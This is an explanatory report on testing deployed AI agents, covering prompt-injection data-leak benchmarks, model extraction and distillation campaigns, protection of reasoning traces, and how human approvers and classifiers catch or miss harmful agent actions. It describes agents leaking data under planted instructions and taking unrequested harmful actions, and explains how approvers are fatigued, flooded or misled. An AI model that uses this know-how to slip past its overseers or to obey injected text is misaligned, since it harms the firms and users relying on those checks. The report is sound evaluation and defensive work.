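|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8% | 11.4% | 87.5% | 81.2% |
| Marking untrusted text | 7.0% | 10.3% | 78.8% | 73.1% |
| Repeating the user's request | 0% | 7.3% | 25.0% | 79.1% |
| Injection detector | 0% | 1.5% | 43.8% | 47.9% |
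| Only the tools the task needs | 3.1% | 1.0% | 50.0% | 83.3% |

With the request repeated, the agent leaked no data on 16 tasks, but it completed only a quarter of its ordinary work. On the larger set, it worked normally and leaked data in 7.3 percent of cases.

The rates are less precise than they look. The paper gives a margin of 0.2 points for GPT-4o's 7.8 percent, but that rate comes from five leaks in 64 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 17 percent. I am more worried about how the researchers detected leaks. The check they print for a wider version of the experiment looks for the exact value in the agent's output or tool logs, but not in the attacker's mailbox. A customer who asks for his balance should see it in the output, so if the main experiment used the same check, some of the leaks counted in the account-information tasks may have been correct answers.

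### FrontierBreach, a vendor's test

PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* found that newer models resist data exfiltration better, though this is a security vendor's own benchmark. PromptArmor took tasks from GDPval, OpenAI's collection of professional work, and inserted attacks modelled on ones its threat researchers had found in real products. In one task, an agent analyses a bond portfolio and recommends a trading strategy. Attacks succeeded in 34.9 percent of cases across the first 21 models, ranging from 2.4 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon to 91.4 percent for Grok 4.5. The rate was 7.6 percent for GPT-6 Astra and 10.0 percent for Claude Fable 5.2.

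These success rates also count attacks that plant ransomware or tamper with a system, so they are not leak rates. PromptArmor acknowledges as limitations that every model ran at a medium effort setting and that this version of the benchmark draws only on GDPval. It also advertises the benchmark as having the highest success rates against leading models, so it had reason to pick strong attacks.

The published margins, such as 3.8 points either way for Astra, are about what you would get if every run were independent. But the percentages fit 210 runs per model, probably 42 scenarios run five times each. If repeats of a scenario tend to give the same result, Astra's real margin could be as wide as about 8 points. Even with the published margins, Astra and Fable 5.2 are too close to tell apart. A firm that wants to use the figures should ask PromptArmor for the results on the exfiltration cases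 alone, and whether it checked what data arrived.

### A permitted recipient and the wrong purpose

The pump maker gives its haulage company suppliers' addresses so that it can collect parts. Suppose someone at the haulage company wants a list of every supplier for a sales campaign and plants a request for it in a delivery note, and the agent sends the list. Neither the address rule nor a search for forbidden data would stop the message, because the haulage company is an approved recipient and has already seen many of the addresses. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (2026) describes how legitimate work and theft now use the same interface, and how permission to read a document generally does nothing to prevent copying it elsewhere.

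The testers can still score such a case if their list of entitlements includes the purpose. The haulier is entitled to an address only for a collection that a buyer has ordered, so any other address is a leak. The testers must then compare each message with the buyer's orders, which takes longer than searching for a marker.

Marker data can also help after a list has been sent. If the firm puts an invented contact in the copy that only the haulier receives, and a sales company writes to that contact, the firm knows the sales company's data came from the haulier's copy. But the haulier may have misused a list that the agent was right to send, and the testers shouldn't count that against the agent.

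### A secret spread over several answers

A supplier can learn the price of the rival's gasket without asking for it directly. He can ask whether $4.50 would beat the best offer, then try $4.25 or $4.75 depending on the answer. Each honest yes or no halves the range of possible prices, so seven answers are enough to find one price among 100. No single answer contains the price, and any buyer might give one of them in a normal negotiation.

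The closest published test is in *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025), which gives an agent six tools for a single task. Several of the tools return a fragment of private information along with something the task needs. The agent leaks if it reports a sensitive conclusion that can be drawn only by combining the fragments. In one example, Qwen3-32B inferred from a coded entry that a person had a criminal-justice record and reported it, though the task didn't call for it, while GPT-5.4 left it out. In a separate review, people agreed with the automatic judgments of task completion and leaks 90.3 percent of the time.

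In the gasket case, the supplier works out the rival's price from replies sent over several weeks, so a judge that reads one message at a time will pass every reply. The testers have to score all the replies to a supplier together. They can ask someone who knows the trade to estimate a range for the rival's price before and after reading every reply that one invented supplier received. If the range shrinks from a dollar to a few cents, the agent has leaked the price, even though each message was acceptable on its own. One remedy is for the agent to tell suppliers only whether they have won the order, which reveals one bit per order.

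## Measuring resistance to model extraction

A supplier can work out the price of a gasket from seven of a purchasing agent's honest answers, but a competitor with several thousand could train a model that bargains much as the agent does. He would never need to trick the agent, so testers have no successful attacks to count. They have to measure how well a model trained on the answers would copy the agent, and how many answers the competitor could collect before the defenders stopped him.

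### Kinds of model theft

Training a model on another model's answers is called *distillation*. Developers often distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, as Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges, so distillation is theft only when done without permission. The copy behaves like the original but has different parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. A competitor can also use queries to calculate the original's parameters, though researchers have recovered all of them only for small or simple models. Stealing the stored parameter files, known as weight theft, would give the competitor the exact model without any queries.

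Weight theft needs a separate test because the agent's replies don't show whether an attacker could reach the weight files. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections, it categorized safeguards on the deployed model separately from security for the weights.

A competitor may also want the system prompt, the standing instructions that the firm wrote for its agent. The competitor can give these to its own model, but doesn't get anything the firm's model learned from ten years of negotiations. Nguyen and Husain (2025), in *Penetration Testing of Agentic AI*, tried 13 prompts on a mock university system, using five models and two agent frameworks. Seven of the prompts sought the agents' roles, instructions or lists of tools, and none tried to copy a model. The agents refused 41.5 percent of all attempts, and Nguyen and Husain infer that more than half of the malicious prompts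 succeeded. That may overstate the success rate, because one of the 13 prompts was a baseline request for legitimate data and the models sometimes made up an output instead of refusing or complying. Since a model may make up its reply, testers checking for a leaked system prompt should compare the reply with the real text.

A report has to define "extraction", because the word means retrieving information from data in the Department of Defense manual.

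### Accuracy and agreement

Distillation succeeds by degrees. A copy trained on 50 replies will be poor and one trained on 50,000 may be nearly as good as the original, so a pass rate would depend on the quality threshold the testers chose. They should instead plot the copy's quality against the number of queries and their cost.

Quality has two measures. *Accuracy* is the share of test cases in which the copy gives the right answer. *Agreement*, which researchers often call fidelity, is the share in which it gives the same answer as the original, right or wrong. If *M* is the original, *C* is the copy, and each of *n* test cases has an input *x* and a right answer *y*, then

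accuracy = (number of cases where *C*(*x*) = *y*) / *n*

agreement = (number of cases where *C*(*x*) = *M*(*x*)) / *n*.

The purchasing agent writes prose, so the testers first have to reduce each reply to a decision, such as accepting an offer, rejecting it or asking for a lower price. Two replies agree if they contain the same decision, even if the wording differs.

Suppose the testers set aside 500 enquiries on which no copy trains, and experienced buyers settle the right response to each. The firm's model gets 82 percent of them right. Each answer costs the competitor 20 cents, mostly for running his invented suppliers. In this invented example, the testers train five copies:

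| Answers collected | Cost | Copy's accuracy | Copy's agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 60% | 55% |
| 500 | $100 | 66% | 63% |
| 2,000 | $400 | 72% | 71% |
| 8,000 | $1,600 | 77% | 78% |
| 32,000 | $6,400 | 79% | 82% |

The top row shows the model that the competitor could have had without the firm's answers, so only the improvement over it counts as theft. That model is 22 points less accurate than the original, and 8,000 answers close 17 points of the gap. Another 24,000 answers cost three times as much as the first 8,000 and add two points. With 500 test cases, each accuracy figure has a margin of error of about four points either way, so the testers would need more cases to be sure of the two-point gain.

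A copy's accuracy can differ a good deal from its agreement with the original. If both are right 80 percent of the time, they could agree on anything from 60 to 100 percent of cases, depending on how often they make the same mistakes. A competitor who wants a good negotiator cares about accuracy. Agreement, including on mistakes, matters to a supplier who wants to predict the lowest offer the agent will turn down, and to an attacker who wants a copy to practise prompt injections on.

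### What researchers have recovered

The first well-known extractions were cheap because the models were simple. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) attacked models on Amazon's and BigML's prediction services, which returned a confidence score with each prediction. For a logistic regression, a model that weights each input and adds up the results, every score gives an equation in the unknown weights, and enough equations determine them all. Extracting two Amazon models took 650 and 1,485 queries, which cost cents at the time. Tramèr and colleagues showed that harmful extraction was still possible when a provider returned predictions without scores.

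In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2020), Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues separated two goals of extraction, accuracy and agreement with the target model. They recovered the parameters of small two-layer networks directly, using roughly a million queries for a network of about 100,000 parameters. They also explained that training on a model's answers can't produce a perfect copy, because training involves random choices and two models trained on the same data will still disagree on some inputs.

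In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) applied the method to commercial language models. For under $20, they recovered the entire final layer of two older OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, up to some mathematical symmetries. They also found the exact width of GPT-3.5 Turbo's internal representation and estimated that recovering its final layer would cost under $2,000. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make the attack harder. The final layer alone can't reproduce an agent's ability to negotiate, so distillation is a greater threat to the pump maker.

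### The campaigns of 2026

Developers have reported real distillation attacks at volumes that no test has approached. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges. By September, Anthropic had found further campaigns by seven Chinese labs, and its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives counts for five. The daily averages below are simple division.

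| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

These are one company's accusations against its competitors, and outsiders can't check the evidence. The counts also don't directly measure how much training data the competitors obtained. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean material it had already collected. Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and showed the customers its answers, and Moonshot kept at least some of those exchanges for training. However, the counts leave out any campaigns that Anthropic missed.

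Neither account gives a figure for how good any copy became. Anthropic says its own research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than these labs collected, so the largest campaigns may have continued well past the point where additional exchanges helped most.

Anthropic found the campaigns by looking across accounts. In February it described identical patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing in DeepSeek's traffic. It matched details in Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff, and compared the timing of MiniMax's campaign with the company's product plans. Each request could look harmless alone, but tens of thousands of variations on one request, sent from hundreds of accounts and aimed at the same narrow skill, revealed the campaigns.

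A limit on each account's use would have caught little of this. Xiaomi's traffic came through more than 1,500 accounts, averaging about 13 requests per account per day. Even at Alibaba's peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day, its 3,500 or more accounts averaged at most about 850 each, which a legitimate automated program can easily reach. In February, Anthropic described a proxy network, a service that resells access, that ran over 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests.

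Some collection leaves no attack traffic. According to Anthropic's September account, SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. The pump maker is exposed in the same way, because a genuine supplier could sell his correspondence with the agent to a competitor, and the defenders would see only ordinary business.

### Protecting the reasoning

Answers are most valuable to a distiller when they include a *reasoning trace*, the working a model writes before its final answer. Developers now hide or summarise these traces and test whether attackers can recover them. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes an internal test in which strong automated attackers adapted their methods to the model. Their average success rate was 54.0 percent against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2 percent against GPT-6.2 Astra with new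 ones.

This is a large improvement in one safeguard, but an average doesn't show whether any single technique works reliably, which is what a distiller most wants to know. A rate of 0.2 percent could mean that every technique nearly always fails, or that one technique in 500 always works. Anthropic's September account describes a lab that sent over 12,000 test requests, each with a different technique. Most failed, and the lab then ran a larger campaign with the techniques that had worked. Testers should therefore report the success rate of the best technique, measured again on fresh attempts, as well as the average.

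Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) gives early evidence that new methods have cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99 percent. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that Anthropic measured this as a 10- to 100-fold drop in the reasoning tokens, or pieces of text, that distillers extract. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* points out that Anthropic took the measurements itself, on its own platform, and that the drop doesn't prove that attackers stopped using other providers. Anthropic also said it had not yet seen a very sophisticated and persistent attempt to get round the defences, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial*, so the figure is weak evidence of how well they would resist an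 adaptive attacker.

A 90 percent cut in data doesn't make a copy 90 percent worse. On the invented curve for the pump maker, a competitor cut from 32,000 answers to 3,200 would still reach about 73 percent agreement instead of 82. A hundredfold cut would leave him with 320 answers and agreement not much higher than when he started. The real effect depends on where the distiller was on the curve before the cut, which can't be determined from Anthropic's percentage.

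The curve also depends on what the distiller does after collecting the data. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) object that researchers usually test a defence immediately after distillation, even though an attacker can keep training. When Javaheri and colleagues continued training with reinforcement learning, some defences that had looked effective failed. Simple attacks using data that current services readily provide improved the copy's reasoning as much as sophisticated attacks that extract the full hidden traces.

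If that holds generally, counting stolen reasoning tokens overstates the protection, because a distiller can do without the exact traces. Javaheri and colleagues conclude that any defence is probably ineffective if it leaks enough to reconstruct the reasoning approximately. They think defences that examine whole batches of requests might work better. Reinforcement learning still takes money and skill, which is a reason to include its cost in the curve. Providers can also raise the cost. CNN Chile reports that since 24 September Anthropic has charged for some requests it blocks.

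### Time to detection

The defenders can't prevent a competitor from asking reasonable questions, but they can limit how many he gets answered. Their main measure is the time from the first query of a campaign to its detection, together with the number of queries answered by then. If the campaign runs at *r* queries a day and the defenders need *T* days, the competitor has about

*Q* = *r* × *T*

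answers. The testers can then read the copy's quality at *Q* off the curve.

The time an operator takes to ban accounts can be misleading on its own. Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, sometimes in under two hours, according to CNN Chile, and KultureGeek says that time is counted from the start of an operation. At Alibaba's peak rate, two hours would have been enough for about 250,000 exchanges, more than the 150,000 that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February. The two-hour figure also describes only the quickest cases, and a tester would want the typical and slowest times too.

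A ban doesn't always end a campaign. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. The time taken to stop a campaign should therefore include everything up to the point when the attacker no longer gets answers from any account. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax released the model it was training, but hasn't said how many of the 13 million exchanges came before the discovery.

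Testers also need to report false alarms, because defenders could detect campaigns quickly by shutting out every supplier that sends many messages, but the firm would lose a lot of business. Anthropic says that its safety system wrongly flags fewer than 0.1 percent of requests. At a rate of 0.1 percent, the pump maker, whose buyers approve about 360 messages a day, would get about one false alarm every three working days, and its staff could investigate each one by hand. A service with 100 million requests a day would get 100,000 false alarms a day and would have to automate its response.

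### Measuring extraction from the purchasing agent

There seems to be no published operational test in which testers tried to copy the model behind a deployed agent while its operators and defenders worked as usual. The Defense Department's manual and DARPA's SABER programme both list extraction or model stealing as an attack to consider, but neither covers language models. OpenAI's test measures a model and its safeguards, while Anthropic's campaigns show real defenders at work but not how good the copies were. The pump maker would have to combine the two kinds of measurement itself.

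It can't do so in its two-week trial. If the competitor kept his enquiries to a tenth of the firm's mail, or 36 a day, he would collect 360 answers in ten working days, fewer than in the first step of the curve. He would need about 11 weeks to collect 2,000 answers and more than ten months to collect 8,000.

The testers can draw the curve much faster in a separate test. They run a copy of the agent without the buyers, send it 32,000 enquiries, and train models on the answers, including the further training that Javaheri and colleagues recommend. This curve is only approximate, because in service the buyers reject some replies and a real competitor would learn from the ones they let through.

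The test of the defenders has to run at a realistic pace. Over 60 working days, testers posing as suppliers send 36 enquiries a day from several accounts, and nobody warns the defenders. If the defenders shut down the last account on day 25, a competitor would have had 900 answers, enough to bring his model to about 66 percent agreement on the invented curve, 11 points above where it started. If they notice nothing, the firm should still report the result, as more than 60 working days and more than 2,160 answers before detection.

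One live campaign gives only one detection time, and a slower competitor might never set off an alarm. The firm can learn more about its automatic monitoring, though not its staff, by running it on a copy of last year's mail logs with simulated campaigns of different speeds added.

The buyers can do little to detect the extraction, because each of the six sees only about six of the competitor's enquiries among her 60 messages a day. A buyer might notice that a supplier asks many questions and never sells anything, but the competitor could avoid this by filling a few small orders. The defenders can compare enquiries with orders across all the accounts and look for accounts that ask about the same narrow range of cases.

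The buyers still slow the competitor down, because one of them has to approve every answer and they would probably notice if the mail suddenly doubled. If the firm replaced their approval with an automated check, the competitor could send 2,000 enquiries in a night, and the defenders would have hours instead of weeks to notice him.

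## Measuring what the operator catches

Replacing buyers' approval with an automated check is faster, but it removes a person who can reject a draft. The buyers in the pump maker's trial stopped 28 of 30 harmful drafts, which suggests that removing their approval could let many more through. But in some published tests, people approving agents' actions stopped only about one harmful action in ten. Before the firm relies on its own figure, it has to know what was counted and how much of the result was due to the trial itself.

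### Hits, false alarms and time

The operator's *hit rate*, *h*, is the share of harmful actions she stops, here 28 of 30, or 93 percent. With so few drafts, the true rate could plausibly be from 79 to 98 percent. Her *false-alarm rate*, *f*, is the share of legitimate actions she stops. If the six buyers also rejected 71 of the 3,570 harmless messages in the trial, *f* is 2 percent.

Neither rate means much alone, because a buyer who rejected every draft would have a perfect hit rate. Psychologists who study detection combine the two as

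*d*′ = *z*(*h*) − *z*(*f*),

where *z* turns a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so that 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes about 1. The buyers' *d*′ is 1.50 + 2.05, or 3.55. Someone who can't tell harmful drafts from harmless ones scores 0. If a buyer becomes more suspicious without becoming more perceptive, both rates rise and *d*′ stays the same. The formula is an approximation, since it assumes that her suspicion varies in the same way for both kinds of draft.

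*Time to intervene* is how long the operator takes to stop a problem after she could first have seen it. It matters little if the agent has to wait for her approval before acting. But suppose the buyer only watches while the agent sends its own mail, and the gateway holds each message for ten minutes. If she objects after eleven minutes, the message containing the price has already been sent, and the testers should record a miss. They should report the share of harmful actions the operator stopped in time, along with her typical and slowest times.

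Testers also have to decide what counts as stopping an attack. A buyer who deletes the rival's price from a draft and sends the rest has prevented the leak. A buyer who rejects the draft because it is rude has also prevented it, but she would have approved a politer draft with the same price in it. The testers can count both as stops and ask the buyers afterwards what they noticed.

### When both have to fail

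The earlier formula for attacks that have to get past the operator, *s* = *a* × (1 − *h*), where *a* is the share of attacks that steer the agent, holds only if the testers measure *h* on the drafts that attacks actually produce. Written with probabilities, it is

P(success) = P(agent steered) × P(operator misses | agent steered).

The bar means "given that". In the trial this is 30/300 × 2/30, or 0.7 percent. The condition is easy to lose when one team tests the agent and another tests the buyers. Suppose half of all attacks are crude and half are careful:

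| Attacks | Steer the agent | Get past the buyer | Do both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude | 2% | 10% | 0.2% |
| Careful | 18% | 70% | 12.6% |
| Average | 10% | 40% | 6.4% |

The true rate is 6.4 percent, higher than the 4 percent from multiplying the two averages. Nine in ten drafts the buyer sees come from careful attacks, so she misses 64 percent of what she sees, above the 40 percent average. In general, the true rate equals the product of the averages plus the covariance between the two chances, which is 2.4 percentage points here.

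Attackers have good reason to make that covariance positive. A false story that persuades the agent may reach the draft and persuade the buyer too, and neither can tell from an email whether the supplier has really moved. Attackers can also target the operator directly. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) reports an experiment in which attackers flooded simulated approvers with requests. Against one type of approver, the flood always worked when the system set no limit on requests, and it still worked in 45 to 60 percent of cases under most designs with limits. The experiment used assumed models of fatigue, so the rates may not apply to people, but it shows how an attacker could lower *h*. The covariance can also be negative, for example if the text that best steers the agent makes it write strange drafts.

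The pump maker can avoid the error by saving the harmful drafts that real attacks produced during the agent's test, then showing its buyers those drafts instead of ones that testers invented.

Some harmful actions may never reach the operator. If only a share *c* of them needs her approval, the success rate becomes

*a* × (1 − *c* × *h*).

If the buyers approve emails but the agent can also write to a delivery portal without approval, and *c* is 80 percent, the rate rises from 0.7 to 2.5 percent with the same buyers. Operators also lower *c* themselves. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking.

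### Anthropic's comparison of people and a classifier

In a test run by Anthropic, only 143 of 1,053 paid professional testers (13.6 percent) stopped a dangerous command. Auto mode's classifier, a model that judges each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89 percent). Anthropic sells the product that this result favours. It hired the testers through a research vendor and didn't tell them which behaviour it was measuring. It describes the commands only as clearly dangerous, and none ran when a tester approved it.

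The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers stopped six that the classifier allowed. Both caught 137 commands, and neither caught 110. If their mistakes had been independent, the testers would have stopped about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. They stopped six, and chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. Adding one of these testers behind the classifier would have raised the hit rate only from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

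The testers stopped about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate did not change. The drop may be due to fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. The testers who reached 50 prompts may have included more people who click quickly.

Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for either side of this test. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes an earlier version, reports that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's own staff, but does not list the blocked actions. The classifier missed 17 percent of 52 dangerous actions that agents had attempted in real sessions. Because the sample is small, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. At these rates, if one action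 in 1,000 were dangerous, 10,000 actions would produce about eight correct blocks and 40 mistaken ones. Anthropic says that after a mistaken block the agent usually just has to retry once, so this may be acceptable in programming, but wrongly blocking an order for parts could do the pump maker more harm.

The company also compared real sessions that its safety monitoring had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. But a model graded the harm, and the report doesn't say that users were randomly assigned to modes. The percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions the monitoring flagged in each mode, so the ratio between them may not hold for sessions in general.

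The comparison is good evidence that people who click through prompts in a study stop very little, but weaker evidence about a buyer reading a letter that goes out in her own name. Anthropic conceded in its earlier account that switching to the classifier is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully, and it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

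### Watching an agent at work

Supervision can also mean watching. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, gave 22 people 16 tasks on mock websites, each containing one manipulative design, such as a pre-ticked consent box. Participants did eight tasks themselves and watched recordings of an OpenAI agent doing the other eight. They could let the recording run, which counted as approval, or skip the task.

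The paper reports that supervising the agent made people less likely to fall for 14 of the 16 designs, but its table shows only ten improvements, with four ties and two declines. With the pre-ticked box, 80 percent of the people supervising the agent avoided the manipulation, against 33 percent of those working alone. With a site that falsely implied visitors had to register, only 25 percent of the supervisors avoided it, against 40 percent of those working alone. Each percentage is based on only about 11 people, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

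Much of the improvement probably came from the agent. In an earlier phase without supervisors, it had avoided 11 of the designs and stopped to ask for confirmation on the other five. On those five, between 25 and 82 percent of its supervisors avoided the manipulation. An evaluator who scored each pause as safe would have missed the cases in which the supervisor then told the agent to go ahead.

Participants also noticed less when they supervised an agent. When asked whether they had seen anything manipulative, 66 percent said no, compared with 59 percent when they worked alone. Tang and colleagues call this attentional tunnelling, meaning that people looked at the item the agent had chosen and ignored the rest of the page. Participants often avoided harm without recognising the trick, because they ended the task when the agent did something unexpected. For the pump maker that would count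 as a hit, but ending tasks this way might also cause many false alarms, which the study did not measure.

An operator can appear to check an agent's work and still miss the problem. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, October 2026) separates three easily confused kinds of oversight. *Perceived oversight* is how carefully people think they checked and how confident they are. *Behavioural oversight* is what they visibly did, such as reading the code or running a test. *Effective oversight* is whether they found and fixed the defect. In the study, 36 people completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks did not reveal.

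The 71 usable cases with a hidden defect went as follows:

| Stage | Cases |
|---|---|
| The participant did some checking beyond the supplied checks | 65 |
| The checking concerned a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| It produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| The participant recognised the defect | 30 |
| The participant fixed it | 28 |

The other two of the 28 fixes came through general checks or direct editing. The largest drop is between the first two rows, where people reran an existing example or asked the agent to check its own work. In one task the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the example couldn't show this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the balance should then be zero.

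People's confidence was a poor guide to whether they had caught the defect. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. Time was a better guide, as people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on defects they resolved and 5.8 on those they missed. The pump maker can see from its logs that a buyer opened a draft and spent 40 seconds on it. But if she spent that time correcting the grammar, it would look like oversight even though the draft still went out with the price in it.

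The study deliberately used accidental defects, which no attacker had tried to hide, and the detection rate ranged from 8 percent in one task to 75 percent in another. The overall rate of 39 percent therefore describes this set of tasks and shouldn't be used as a general hit rate for people supervising agents.

### Fatigue and rare attacks

*Approval fatigue* is the tendency of people who face many requests to stop reading them closely. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a study of permission prompts, only three of 16 participants said they read the prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to make them go away. A record of past approvals is therefore a poor basis for deciding what an agent may do next. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. *Options, Not Clicks* proposes limiting permissions to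 a particular folder or recipient, so that a careless click grants less.

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code that agents had submitted to public projects. On average, each reviewer's approval rate rose between the earlier and later halves of the record, and the overall rate rose from 30.1 to 36.8 percent. Comments per review fell by 22 percent from the reviewers' first reviews to their latest. Approvals of code written by people fell over the same months, so reviewers hadn't simply become more lenient. But the agents were updated during the period, and Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality. If the code improved, approving more of it and commenting less could both be sensible.

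People's responses also depend on the kind of request. Anthropic reports that its users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents but only 3 percent of requests to take a single action. Users reviewing a plan are deciding how the work should be done, whereas repeated requests to run commands interrupt them.

Even operators who aren't tired miss more attacks when attacks are rare, because people who seldom see one come to expect none. The closest comparison is research on phishing, in which attackers send people deceptive emails. *A Survey on Human and Personality Vulnerability Assessment in Cyber-security* (2021) describes an experiment by Sawyer and Hancock, who gave 30 trained students 300 emails each and set the share of attacks at 1, 5 or 20 percent. The students were least accurate at 1 percent, but each student's score at that rate is very rough because it rests on only three attacks.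 The vigilance decrement, a decline in attention over a long watch, is a separate effect. *Human Cognition through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks* (2020) suggests it may be important in such attacks but calls for more research.

A further difficulty in office work is that people open their mail to communicate, and checking whether it is genuine comes second, as *SoK* (2022), a review of phishing studies, points out. The pump maker's buyer likewise reads a draft mainly to see whether it will get her the parts by Thursday.

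In the trial, fewer than one in a hundred of the messages the buyers handled were harmful. In service it might be one in 10,000. If the hit rate fell to 50 percent as a result, and attacks steered the agent as often as before, the share of attacks that succeed would rise from 0.7 to 5 percent. Measuring the hit rate at realistic rates is slow. If one draft in 1,000 were harmful, the firm, which handles 360 messages a day, would need 83 working days to see 30 harmful drafts. Anthropic avoided the wait by showing each person a single dangerous command, but it needed more than a thousand people. The pump maker has six people to test, so it would have to plant the saved drafts slowly over several months.

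### Knowing about the test

Firms that run phishing simulations don't tell staff when the fake attacks will arrive, because people who expect one look harder. The students in Sawyer and Hancock's study knew it was about phishing, so their accuracy when 1 percent of emails were attacks was probably better than it would have been in an ordinary inbox.

The programming study gives some idea of how much suspicion can matter. After three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had done, and the share of hidden defects that people fixed then rose from 28 to 51 percent. One participant told Dissanayake and colleagues about starting to suspect a trap and checking more thoroughly. Practice may explain part of the rise. The extra alertness may also have been brief. People fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct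 result came in between. That last group had only six people, so this is only weak evidence.

At the other extreme, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, gave 303 people ordinary tasks with a compromised agent, in settings such as recruitment and healthcare, without any sign that the study was about security. Only 8.6 percent noticed that something was wrong, and technical experts did worse in some scenarios. The figure measures how many people noticed an attack, which differs from a hit rate because people can notice an attack without stopping it, or stop it by accident. Still, it is probably closer to everyday behavior than the scores of participants who have just learned that they failed.

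The pump maker's buyers know that a test will come at some point in six months, which could make them more careful throughout. The firm can check for this by comparing their false alarm rate in the trial with the rate before anyone mentioned a test. Suppose they rejected 6 percent of harmless drafts in the trial and 2 percent before. With a hit rate of 93 percent in the trial, their *d*′ is about 3.06. If they are just as perceptive in an ordinary week but less suspicious, their hit rate at 2 percent false alarms would be about 84 percent. If one attack in ten steers the agent, 1.6 percent of attacks would then succeed, more than twice the rate in the trial. If their attention also lapses in ordinary weeks, *d*′ falls too and the success rate is even higher.

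### The person or the screen

These results support taking the operator out of routine approvals. The people in these tests stopped few attacks, got worse with repetition, and were confident when they were wrong. If an automated check also stops most of what they would have stopped, their approval adds delay and a false sense of safety.

Wang and colleagues reply that the people are necessary but the approval screens are bad. An automated judge has to infer what the user wants from a vague request, and attackers can try to manipulate the judge as well as the agent. Some of the facts needed to decide a case aren't in any prompt. For example, the buyer may know that her supplier has just leased a new workshop, but a check based only on the email can't take that into account.

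An approval prompt typically shows a command but not its effect. An operator may see a routine request to build a program and have no way of knowing, however carefully she reads it, that a component supplied by an attacker will read her private keys during the build. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files and traced the causes to the model, the software around it and the user who reviews its requests.

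*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a better screen helps people catch harmful requests from an agent. Eighty volunteers, 20 on each of four screens, made 960 decisions about requests, half of them harmful. In one scenario, the user has told the agent to send the auditor only totals, but the agent asks to send a file that it had earlier filled with raw invoice data. The recipient and the file name both look fine. The most detailed screen quotes the user's instruction and shows that the attachment contains raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The *d*′ values below are calculated from the published approval rates.

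| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | *d*′ | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 1.26 | 16 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 1.45 | 23 s |
| Details, user's instruction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 1.60 | 39 s |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 1.77 | 33 s |

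As the screens improved, reviewers became more cautious and rejected more legitimate requests too. But *d*′ also rose, so they were better at telling harmful requests from legitimate ones. Most of the gain came from giving people the facts. Hossain and colleagues estimate that also stating the consequence cut harmful approvals by 7.9 points after adjustment, but the interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 more, so it may have had no effect. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved seven of 30 harmful requests on each of the last two screens.

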